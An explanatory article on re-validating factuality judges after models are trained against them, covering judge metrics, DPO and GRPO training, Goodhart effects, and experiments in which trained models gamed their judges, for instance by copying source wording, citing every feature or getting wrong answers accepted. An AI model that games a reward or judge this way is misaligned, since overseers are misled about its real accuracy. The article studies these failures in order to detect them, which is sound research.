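# Checking factuality judges again after a model has been trained against them

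## What a factuality judge measures, and why a check made before training can expire

Language models write text that mixes true statements with false ones, and checking it by hand is slow and expensive. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) hired annotators to check short model-written biographies against Wikipedia, at about four dollars per biography. Researchers have therefore built factuality judges, which are automatic systems that label claims or whole texts as true or as supported by evidence. A text's judge score is the share of its claims that the judge accepts, and its human score is the share that human annotators accept.

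Factuality judges were first used to measure finished models. Developers now also train models to raise the judge score, and a judge used this way is the training judge. Its agreement with people was checked before training, on text that existed then, but training produces a model that writes differently. A higher judge score may mean that the new model makes fewer false claims, that it makes more of the false claims the judge tends to miss, or both. Finding out requires re-validation, which means measuring the judge's agreement with people again, on outputs of the model trained against it.

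### From a biography to a score

Suppose a user asks a model about Marta Velden, a botanist invented for this example, and the model replies:

> Marta Velden was a Dutch botanist, born in Utrecht in 1921. She studied at Leiden University, taught in Paramaribo for eleven years and described forty species of orchid. She received the Linden Medal in 1967, edited a journal of tropical botany and died in 1988. Her notebooks are a joy to read.

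A claim-based judge uses a language model to break the reply into short statements, searches for evidence on each one, and then uses a language model to compare each statement with its evidence.

| Extracted claim | Evidence retrieved | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Velden was a Dutch botanist | Encyclopedia entry agrees | Supported |
| She was born in Utrecht in 1921 | Encyclopedia entry agrees | Supported |
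| She studied at Leiden University | University page agrees | Supported |
| She taught in Paramaribo for eleven years | Encyclopedia entry gives seven years | Unsupported |
| She described forty species of orchid | Nothing on the number | Unsupported |
| She received the Linden Medal in 1967 | List of medallists agrees | Supported |
| She edited a journal of tropical botany | Journal's page agrees | Supported |
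| She died in 1988 | Encyclopedia entry agrees | Supported |

Claim precision is the number of supported claims divided by the number of extracted claims, here 6/8 or 0.75. The detail level is the number of supported claims, here 6. Precision alone favours terse replies: a model that wrote only that Velden was a Dutch botanist and died in 1988 would have a precision of 1.0 and a detail level of 2. A combined measure, F1@K, corrects for this by fixing a number K of supported claims that counts as a complete answer. With C extracted claims, of which S are supported,

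$$P = \frac{S}{C}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K},$$

and the score is zero if S is zero. At K = 10 the full biography has a recall of 0.6 and an F1@K of 0.67, while the two-claim reply gets 0.33.

The choice of K can change a response's score even when the text stays the same. At K = 6, the same Velden biography would score 0.86. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) sets K for each domain to the median number of claims extracted from all the models' responses, whereas *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. Anyone who compares a model before and after training has to keep K fixed, because a K recomputed from the trained model's responses would change with the model.

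"Unsupported" is also a wider category than "false". Song and colleagues had annotators label 320 claims against search results. The results supported 176 claims (55%), contradicted only nine, and were inconclusive for the other 135, which the judge also counts as unsupported. So a low score mostly reflects missing evidence, and a model could raise its score just by sticking to claims that are easy to look up.

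The three best-known claim-based judges differ in which claims they extract and which sources they use to check them. FActScore extracts every statement, checks it against Wikipedia and reports only precision, excluding prompts that the model declined to answer. SAFE, by Wei and colleagues, rewrites each claim to stand alone, discards those it rates irrelevant and checks the rest with Google Search. It also introduced F1@K. VeriScore, by Song and colleagues, uses Google Search and F1@K too, but extracts only verifiable claims, using the neighbouring sentences to resolve pronouns. A judge that extracts every statement would add the remark about Velden's notebooks as a ninth claim, probably find no support for it, and lower the precision to 0.67.

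An entailment judge checks summaries. It receives the source document and a summary, or one sentence of the summary, and labels whether the document supports everything stated there. It doesn't check whether the source is true, so a summary that faithfully repeats an error in the source passes. For questions with one known answer, a short-answer grader compares the model's answer with a reference answer and labels it correct or incorrect, often with a third label for when the model declined to answer.

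### How the judge enters training

Gehrmann (2025) points out in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that a metric that scores finished text and a reward model that scores text during training do the same job, since both take generated text as input and return a measure of its quality. He also recalls that when researchers first trained text generators on metrics that counted words shared with a reference text, the models learned to produce disfluent language that scored well. Factuality judges are far better instruments than word counts, but they enter training in the same two ways.

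In the first, the judge ranks responses before training starts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, sampled ten responses to each prompt and ran VeriScore on all of them. From each set they took the pair with the widest difference in claim precision, provided that the difference exceeded 0.1 and that the two lengths were within about 10% of each other. The length rule was there because the more factual response tends to be the shorter one, and a model trained on such pairs learns to be brief. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model on these pairs of a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ to a prompt $x$, by minimising

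$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives those of a frozen reference copy, usually the starting model, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen response gains probability, relative to the reference copy, faster than the rejected one does. The pairs commonly come from the starting model, in which case the judge has not been run on any of the trained model's writing by the time training ends.

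The second way a judge's scores can enter training is through online reinforcement learning. The model writes new responses throughout training, the judge scores them immediately, and each update makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) compares a response's reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares it with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. For example, if four responses receive 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, the mean is 0.7, so the first gets an advantage of +0.2 and the last two get −0.1 each. Neither method distinguishes a reward for a true claim from a reward for a false claim that the judge accepted.

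Chen and colleagues used GRPO with a reward built on VeriScore. For a response with T claims, F of them supported, the reward is

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{preferred}],$$

where the last term adds $\mu$ if a language model prefers the response to one from the base model. The Velden replies show why the second term is needed. On the first term alone the full biography earns 6/9 and the two-claim reply 2/3, which is the same number. Speed was a practical obstacle as well, since the original VeriScore took about two minutes per response, and the team had to bring that below five seconds before it could serve as a live reward.

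Training of either kind usually includes a brake, the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions. In plain words, the developer takes a response the model has just written, works out how much more probable it is under the model in training than under the reference copy, and subtracts a charge that grows with the ratio:

$$\text{reward} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

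With β at 0.1, a response that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference model incurs a penalty of 0.23, slightly less than the 0.25 of precision that two of Velden's eight claims account for. DPO has no separate penalty term, but a larger β likewise holds the model closer to the reference. This constraint keeps the model's writing nearer to the text on which somebody validated the judge, but it applies whether a change makes the text truer or only raises its score.

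### How developers choose and check a judge

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), short for factuality-aware alignment, illustrates the usual practice. Lin, Gao and colleagues used a judge to rank responses for DPO, as Tian and colleagues had in the earlier FactTune. The FLAME judge split each response into single facts, checked each fact against passages retrieved from Wikipedia and returned the proportion it accepted. They tried six versions, which differed in the checking model, the number of passages, and whether the unit was a fact or a whole sentence.

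To choose among the six versions, Lin and colleagues used a public set of language-model responses in which human annotators had marked the errors. Each version ranked the responses by the number of errors it detected, and the team compared that ranking with the human one using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.34, and the team used the highest-scoring version as the training judge. Ties aside, a correlation of 0.34 means that the judge puts two responses in the same order as people do about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

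That is a modest level of agreement, though perhaps enough to pick the best and worst of four responses, which is what FLAME used the judge for. The check has two bigger limitations. Rank correlation ignores the level of the scores, so a judge that missed exactly half of the errors in every response would still rank the responses perfectly. The responses also all predated the training run, so none of them came from the model that Lin and colleagues later produced.

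That model tended to write shorter and less detailed biographies of people about whom little is known. Its FActScore on biographies was 47.9, against 42.3 for the same base model after standard training. The evaluation was not fully independent of the training, because the version of FActScore that Lin and colleagues chose and their training judge both checked facts with a seven-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on a collection called Super-NaturalInstructions. A held-out judge plays no part in training or in choosing among checkpoints (saved copies of the model). It preferably comes from another model family, meaning a developer whose models do not share data, architecture or training lineage with the training judge.

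FActScore's validation gives a hint of how much a judge's results can depend on which system wrote the text. Min and colleagues compared several automatic judges with human labels on biographies written by InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers. The combined judge in the table accepts a fact only if both a Llama model with retrieved passages and a separate test of word likelihoods accept it.

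| Text written by | Human score | Llama with retrieval | Combined judge | ChatGPT with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5 | 56.6 | 41.1 | 47.6 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 75.4 | 58.7 | 65.1 |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5 | 71.6 | 61.6 | 72.3 |

Min and colleagues claim an error below 2 points, and the combined judge achieves it on the first two systems, but its score for PerplexityAI's text is 9.9 points too low. If the last two rows were one model before and after training, human ratings would show a gain of 13.2 points. The combined judge's scores would show a gain of 2.9, ChatGPT's a gain of 7.2, and those of Llama with retrieval a loss of 3.8. Min and colleagues concluded that the best judge depends on the system being evaluated, and they advised users to run two judges and report how well their scores correlate.

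### The same judge on different text

Three systems writing biographies are a small sample. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) ran a much broader test of entailment judges. They re-evaluated five, two general models from OpenAI and three smaller models built for the task, on a benchmark of 11 human-labelled datasets covering summaries, answers based on retrieved documents and long-form question answering. One dataset mixed several kinds of text, so they split it, which brought the total to 14.

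Two rates describe how accurate a judge is. The true-acceptance rate, s, is the share of true (here, supported) claims that the judge accepts, and the false-acceptance rate, f, is the share of false or unsupported claims that it accepts. Leaderboards usually combine the two into balanced accuracy, the average of s and 1 − f, which can hide large differences between judges. On a dataset of expert questions, GPT-4-turbo and a specialised judge called Bespoke-7B had nearly the same balanced accuracy, about 60%. But GPT-4-turbo accepted 47% of the unsupported claims, while Bespoke-7B was stricter, accepting only 33% of them but also rejecting 47% of the supported ones.

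The rates also vary with the kind of text. GPT-4-turbo accepted 14.5% of the unsupported claims in a set of fact-checked ChatGPT responses and 71.2% of those in a set of news summaries, so a developer who measured f on the first set and assumed it for the second would have underestimated it by a factor of about five. GPT-4-turbo's true-acceptance rate ranged from 68.5% to 97.8% across the datasets.

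The judges also flagged different claims. Godbole and Jia compared GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-7B, the two top judges on the leaderboard. On five of the 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims that either judge called unsupported were flagged by both. Other judges agree more often. Gehrmann had several language models label about 7,800 news summaries, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same label 89% of the time. But every language model he tried matched the human labels on only 70 to 74% of summaries, so those two must both have differed from the human label on at least a fifth of them. Judges that agree may therefore share mistakes, although some of the human labels may also be wrong, since human raters on that benchmark agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

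Godbole and Jia's most telling results for comparing an old model with a new one are their comparisons of whole systems. Six systems summarised the same set of broadcast interviews, and the human labels showed no statistically significant difference between any two of them. GPT-4-turbo found a significant difference in five of the 15 possible pairs. Two of the systems had human-labelled error rates of 19.2% and 19.3%, but GPT-4-turbo put them at 6.3% and 12.6%. If those two had been an earlier and a later checkpoint, a developer could have reported that training had halved or doubled the errors, depending on which came first. The judges' mistakes were about whether a difference existed. When people had found a significant difference, none of the five judges ranked the pair in the wrong direction.

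Some of these errors follow a pattern that a model in training could exploit. Godbole and Jia measured how many of a claim's two-word sequences also appear in the source document. When the overlap was high, the judges often missed unsupported claims, catching only about half of them on summaries and long-form answers. When the overlap was low, they tended to reject claims that the document did support, which penalises heavy paraphrase. A model trained against such a judge could raise its score by copying more of the source's wording, without becoming more accurate. Judges that read long documents in pieces were also more likely to reject a supported claim when its evidence lay in distant parts of the document.

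Measuring s and f once and using them to correct every later score can make the scores less accurate. Godbole and Jia estimated the rates from one system's text in the dataset they had split, then applied the correction to five other systems. When the rates came from the most accurate system, the average error on one set of news summaries rose from 4.5 points without correction to 65.6 points with it. Much of this increase occurred because the most accurate system made too few unsupported claims to estimate f. Training for factuality will tend to create the same shortage. Adjusting the judge's acceptance threshold worked better, reducing the average error on all four parts of the dataset, but it also requires human-labelled text.

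None of the systems in this study had been trained against the judges that scored them, so the study doesn't measure how far such training shifts s and f. It does show that s and f shift between datasets, and that the resulting error differs between systems given the same task, even without such training. Error rates therefore depend on both the judge and the kind of text it scores. Godbole and Jia urge users to validate a judge by hand on new domains and new systems, and a model that has just been trained is a new system.

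The quantity to watch is the judge-human gap, the judge score minus the human score on the same outputs. Had the judge accepted the claim about Velden's eleven years in Paramaribo because a search result mentioned that she taught there, its score for the biography would have been 7/8 against a human 6/8, a gap of 12.5 points. For any reported gain in factuality, the question is whether the gap changed between the untrained and the trained model, because

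$$\text{change in judge score} = \text{change in human score} + \text{change in gap}.$$

Suppose the judge score rises from 70 to 85. If the human score rises from 65 to 80, the gap stays at 5 points and the whole gain is real, even though the judge overrates both models. If the human score rises only from 65 to 68, the gap widens from 5 points to 17, and 12 of the 15 points gained come from the judge's errors.

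## Why a judge's score can outrun factuality: theory, and experiments where the truth is known

Setting the judge's gain beside the human gain shows how many points came from the judge's errors. To see how errors turn into points, write the judge score in terms of the two error rates. Let p be the share of a model's claims that are true. The judge accepts a share s of the true claims and a share f of the false ones, so its score is

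$$J = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

Let the subscript 0 stand for the model before training, 1 for the model after it, and Δ for the change between them. Subtracting the two scores and regrouping gives

$$J_1 - J_0 = (s_0 - f_0)\,\Delta p \;+\; \Delta s\; p_1 \;+\; \Delta f\,(1-p_1).$$

The first term is the real improvement, scaled by how well the judge separated true claims from false ones at the start. The second term is positive if the judge accepts a larger share of the true claims in the new text than in the old, and the third is positive if it accepts a larger share of the false ones. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any training method. It also holds for judges that return a probability, if s and f are the average scores they give to true and false claims.

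### A gain of 14 points, 5 of them real

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of true claims both before and after training, but the share of false claims it accepts rises from 20% to 50%. The share of the model's claims that are true rises from 60% to 65%.

| Per 100 claims | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 60 | 65 |
| True claims accepted | 54 | 58.5 |
| False claims accepted | 8 | 17.5 |
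| Judge score | 62 | 76 |

The judge score rises 14 points and factuality rises 5. In the formula, 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 of the 14 points come from the real improvement, and 0.3 × 35 = 10.5 come from the higher false-acceptance rate.

A frozen judge's f can rise because f is an average over all the false claims a model makes, and the judge accepts some kinds more often than others. Suppose an entailment judge accepts 60% of the false claims that reuse the source's wording and 10% of the rest. If one in five of the untrained model's false claims reuses the wording, f is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20. If training raises that share to four in five, f is 0.50, even though the judge still accepts each kind of claim at the same rate. Training pushes the model toward the kinds the judge accepts more often because an accepted false claim earns the same reward as a true one.

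If neither rate changes, only the first term remains, and the judge gain is (s − f)Δp. Since s − f is at most 1, the judge gain can't exceed the true gain. With s − f at 0.7, a 20-point gain in factuality raises the judge score by 14 points. So when the judge gain is larger than the gain measured by human raters, either the judge's error rates changed, the samples were too small to measure the two gains accurately, or the human labels are noisy enough to understate the improvement.

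The test works in only one direction, because a judge gain smaller than the true gain does not show that f, the false-acceptance rate, has stayed the same. Suppose the true share rises from 60% to 80% while f rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The judge gain is 16 points, less than the true gain of 20, even though f has grown by half. Developers therefore have to measure f directly to know whether it has risen.

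With fixed rates, the gap between the judge score and the true share equals f − (1 − s + f)p, which shrinks as the text gets better. In the example, the gap would have narrowed from 2 points to 0.5 if f had stayed at 0.2. A judge with fixed rates will also show different gaps on easy and hard prompts, so a gap measured on one set of prompts can't serve as a baseline for another.

### Choosing by score inflates the score

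Training isn't necessary for a judge's score to overstate quality. It is enough to pick the highest-scoring of several texts, because a high score is partly quality and partly luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the simplest case. If the score Y is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, and both are normally distributed, then

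$$E[X \mid Y = y] = E[X] + \big(y - E[Y]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

When the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of any gain from selection is real. For example, suppose ten responses to one prompt have a true claim precision that averages 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the judge's errors average zero with the same standard deviation. The highest-scoring response will score about 0.82 on average, but its true precision will average 0.71.

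Developers make this kind of choice when they pick the chosen and rejected responses for DPO, and again when they keep the checkpoint with the highest judge score. In the second case, the winning checkpoint's reported score is too high even if the judge has no systematic weakness, which is one reason not to use the held-out judge to select checkpoints.

A judge's errors that are unrelated to anything in the text average out over thousands of training pairs. But if the judge consistently scores copied phrases too generously, the model can learn to use them.

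The halving also depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and noise and finds only a weak effect when the noise is normal. When the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation between score and quality turns negative among the very highest scores. Claim precision always lies between 0 and 1, so such tails are a more natural concern for rewards that count supported claims and have no upper limit.

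### Four Goodhart effects, applied to a factuality judge

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide it into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial effects. All four can affect a factuality judge, but labels collected before training would reveal only some of them.

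Selection under noise is the regressional effect, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider unavoidable for any inexact measure. But a developer can estimate the two variances from labelled text and apply the discount, so *Embedded Agency* (2019) rates this effect the easiest of the four to overcome.

Extremal effects occur when selection pushes the text into a region where the old relationship between score and truth no longer holds. The judge may rely on a simplification that was good enough for ordinary text. Or the relationship may really be different for the new text, as with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Different text can have this effect even without training. FActScore's combined judge was accurate on two systems but far too harsh on the one that searched the web. *Embedded Agency* compares going from regressional to extremal effects with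 going from interpolation to extrapolation, and notes that extremal effects are harder to anticipate. More labels on the old text don't help much with extremal effects.

The causal effect arises when someone acts on a feature that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. In ordinary summaries, sharing phrases with the source correlates with accuracy, plausibly because both come from following the source closely. A model that copies phrases but attaches them to the wrong person increases the overlap without improving accuracy. Validation on the ordinary summaries would still show overlap to be a good sign that the source supports a summary.

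Adversarial effects involve a second agent. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form the cobra effect, after a (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. Training on a judge's score resembles the bounty because it rewards whatever raises the score, even if the model has no intention of gaming it. The other form requires an agent with its own goals that acts in anticipation of the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for models that could. None of the experiments described below tests for this second form.

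### The rise and fall of real quality under optimisation

Gao and colleagues, who were then at OpenAI, made the first of the modern measurements. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they replaced the human labellers with a reward model of six billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, held back a tenth for validation, and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to score the results.

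They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, they used PPO. They measured how far either method had moved the model with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n, so ten samples give d ≈ 1.2 and a thousand give d ≈ 2.4. The gold score, counted from zero at the start, followed

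$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with separate values of α and β for each method. Roughly, α is how much real quality each unit of distance buys at first and β is how quickly that wears off. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000, where it held.

Calculus shows that under best-of-n the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, approximately in a straight line, so a developer who watches only the proxy can't tell when the gold score has peaked.

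Independent normal noise can't explain such a peak, because under the selection formula a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score, though the gold score rises by less. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects, meaning that the model's writing no longer resembled the text on which the proxy was trained. The same reasoning applies to a factuality run in which the human score falls while the judge score rises, because discounting the judge score for noise would still predict a rise in the human score.

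Several of their other findings bear on the choices a developer makes with a factuality judge:

- Larger proxies had a smaller β, so real quality held out longer.
- A larger language model (6 billion parameters against 1.2 billion) gained less from the optimisation but exploited the proxy about as much.
- The KL penalty, the brake described earlier, bought nothing beyond what stopping early would have. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.
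- Retraining the proxy on fresh labels k times along the way should add βd·log k to the gold score, if the coefficients stay constant. At the distance where a single round peaks, four rounds would then multiply the gain by 2.4. They derived this and did not test it.

DPO shows the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a substitute for the gold score. The curve had half the error of a simple quadratic fit. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

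These curves are only a starting point for factuality, because they measure general preference rather than truth. The gold model also came from the same GPT-3 line as the proxies, and Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason the results might not transfer to human labels. Three experiments from 2026 get around this by training on tasks where a program can check the answer.

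### Judges without an answer key, on school mathematics

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The reward came from a judge, a frozen language model that saw the problem and the solution but not the reference answer, and estimated the probability that the final answer was correct. Wang tested 12 pairings of the two models with eight judges, running GRPO for 150 to 250 steps without a KL penalty. Wang measured true correctness against the reference answers, which played no part in the reward.

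The table shows six of the pairings, in per cent. Accuracy and total acceptance are for 200 held-out problems at the start and at step 150. The last column is f, measured on the model's training samples at the start and over steps 101 to 150, with each judge's threshold fixed to accept 80% of correct answers at the start.

| Judge | Trained model | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (f) |
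|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 33 → 9 | 68 → 100 | 45 → 99 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 33 → 25 | 57 → 91 | 27 → 86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 33 → 33 | 47 → 58 | 16 → 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 33 → 30 | 60 → 88 | 28 → 76 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 33 → 21 | 59 → 94 | 27 → 89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 61 → 61 | 66 → 78 | 22 → 54 |

In the last row, accuracy ends where it began, so the first term of the formula is zero and changes in error rates account for the entire 12-point rise in acceptance. In the first row, the model got much worse while its judge came to accept everything. Across all 12 pairings, no average gain in held-out accuracy exceeded 4 points at any step.

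A weak training recipe could explain part of this, so Wang checked by using the correct answers as the reward. The larger model then gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so for that model the judge was the obstacle. The smaller model gained 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so its flat accuracy is weak evidence about the judges, though its rising f is still informative about them.

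The accepted wrong answers look like ordinary mistakes, with no special phrases or formatting tricks for a filter to catch. In one, the 1.5B model correctly works out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then adds these up to 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge gave that solution a score of 0.82. A false date in an otherwise sound biography would be about as hard to notice.

Better judges were fooled less. Wang measured each judge's initial skill as the probability that it scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one, and this correlated at −0.69 with how far f eventually rose. Within each family the larger judge was fooled less, but size was a poor guide across families. Of the wrong answers that the 7B and 8B judges would have rejected at the start, the 0.5B model eventually got 37% past the Qwen judge, 67% past Llama and 85% past OLMo. Wang also tested whether the difference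 in ability between the judge and the trained model determines how quickly the judge is fooled. In one planned comparison, the pairing with the wider difference reached the halfway mark 3.5 times sooner, the opposite of what that idea predicts. But 12 pairings were too few to formally separate the effect of this difference from that of the judge's initial skill, and only one judge was smaller than the model it trained.

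Training with the 7B judge also produced a false signal of learning, as the small model's accuracy on its own training samples rose from 23% to 47%. When Wang tested the step-50 checkpoint on held-out problems, accuracy had risen by 15 points for random samples but by only 2.6 points, within the margin of error, when the model gave its single most probable answer. The samples had mostly converged on what the model would have answered anyway. A factuality comparison made at a high sampling temperature could pick up the same effect, and the improvement would be real only for users who sample that way.

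The experiments cover one task, with small models and judges that answer yes or no without reasoning. Wang discloses that Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, did all the computations and wrote the manuscript, and that he checked the figures and numbers himself. The rise in f is large and consistent enough across judges that these limitations cast more doubt on its size than on whether it occurred.

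### Verifiers with known defects

Wang's judges differed from one another in many ways at once, whereas *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) starts with an exact verifier and introduces one flaw at a time. The task uses access rules like those that decide whether an AI agent may use a tool. Each case has ten features, such as the tool, the target and the user's role, and the model must explain a decision by citing the features that mattered. Because there are only 124,416 possible cases, a program can find every minimal set of features that settles the decision. The true reward combines precision and recall over the cited features, much as F1@K does for claims, and deducts points for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

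A model with four billion parameters was trained for 150 steps against each verifier. Its true reward on held-out rules was 0.731 before this training.

| Training verifier | Defect | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) |
| Sufficiency | Ignores superfluous features | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision, not the reasons | 0.714 |
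| Noisy, 5% | Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 0.821 |
| Noisy, 15% | Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Coarse | Confuses related features | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Outdated | Lacks one of the rules | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Language model | Claude Haiku reads off the cited features | 0.865 |

The sufficiency verifier checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision, so the model learned to cite nearly everything. In one late example, it cited eight features when only three mattered. In the first of the two runs, the verifier's score on held-out cases finished at 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. The outcome-only verifier instead gave full marks to almost every response. This left GRPO-style training with no score differences to learn from, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps.

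Some verifier defects did not harm training. The outdated verifier's scores ended more than 0.3 below the truth, yet the model trained against it did as well as the model trained against the exact verifier. This kind of training uses differences between responses to the same prompt, so a verifier whose scores are all too high or too low can still train a model well if it orders the responses correctly, though it would be useless for reporting the size of the gain.

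Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues tested every verifier except the language-model judge on prepared texts and measured its selection error, which is how often it preferred the worse of two texts. The error was 0.504 for the outcome-only verifier, about chance, and 0.208 for sufficiency. After the training runs, they repeated the audit on cases like those used in training and included the judge. Combined with the share of steps that carried any signal, the new selection errors tracked the damage closely. For the same amount of misordering, verifiers that overrated the text did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated it. The judge had a selection error of 0.090 in this second audit and slightly underrated the text. The team had informally expected it to fail because its scores at the start of training were too generous, but it did no measurable harm, though they ran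 it only once.

They then repeated the work with other software, other settings and a second base model. Sufficiency training did worse than exact training in all ten repeat runs, by more than two standard errors in seven. But the damage was smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with 0.218 in the original experiments, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. An audit before training can therefore show that a judge is dangerous, but not how large the damage will be.

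If the asymmetry carries over to factuality, it gives a reason to choose between judges with equal balanced accuracy. GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-7B scored nearly the same on Godbole and Jia's expert questions, but Bespoke-7B accepted fewer unsupported claims, so it would be the safer of the two to train against. Judges that treat missing evidence as lack of support, as VeriScore does, also err on the strict side.

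Arunkumar and colleagues also found that a combined score can hide low precision. They tested the model that had learned to cite everything on real access policies it had never seen. Its precision tied for the lowest of any version, but its combined F1 was the highest because it cited nearly every feature, which gave it a recall of 0.965. F1@K could hide an equivalent change in a model that writes biographies, so any comparison needs to report precision and level of detail separately.

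### A judge whose gap stayed put

Training against a judge that has no answer key can also work. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on competition mathematics for 100 GRPO steps. Their judge, a 26-billion-parameter model built by their own company, estimated the probability that the final answer was correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, so that answers scored at 0.8 would be right about 80% of the time, and then froze it.

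| Reward | Accuracy on 500 held-out problems |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge on the same base model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The random reward is a useful control because some Qwen models improve at mathematics under almost any reinforcement learning. Here it produced almost no improvement. Training with the calibrated judge worked as well as training with the answer key.

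Agnihotri and Kapoor also recorded whether each of the 25,600 answers the model wrote during the run was correct, in effect re-validating the judge continuously. The judge's average score stayed 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy throughout. Its calibration error, the typical distance between the stated probability and the actual frequency, was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge.

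The difference from Wang's results is hard to attribute to a single cause. The ratio of judge size to model size doesn't explain it, because this judge was about 15 times the size of the model it trained, and so was the 7B judge whose false-acceptance rate tripled against Wang's smallest model. Calibration can't fully explain it either, since the ordinary judge on the same base model also produced a real gain. Other possible causes are that the judge here was much larger in absolute terms, the run was shorter, and there was a small KL penalty. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each reward once, with a judge their company makes, so an independent replication would be useful.

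Even this judge lost its calibration on harder material. When training used only the 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge's average probability was 0.28 and the true accuracy was 0.17, so the judge had gone from slightly underrating answers to markedly overrating them. The share of wrong answers that it passed stayed at 9 to 10% throughout the run, so the model wasn't learning to exploit it. The gap grows when fewer answers are correct, even at fixed error rates, and the judge had also been calibrated on answers of mixed difficulty. In factuality work, a judge calibrated on biographies of famous people may similarly overrate biographies of obscure people from the first training step.

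### Good agreement overall, poor choices within a prompt

A judge can also do respectably in validation and still provide a poor training signal. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Across all the responses, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference quality scores supplied with the data. But using GPT-5's scores to pick the best response to each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choices that perfect choices would have achieved.

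The overall correlation made the judge look better than it was, because some prompts draw good responses from every model and others draw poor ones, and the judge could tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the comparisons between responses were ties.

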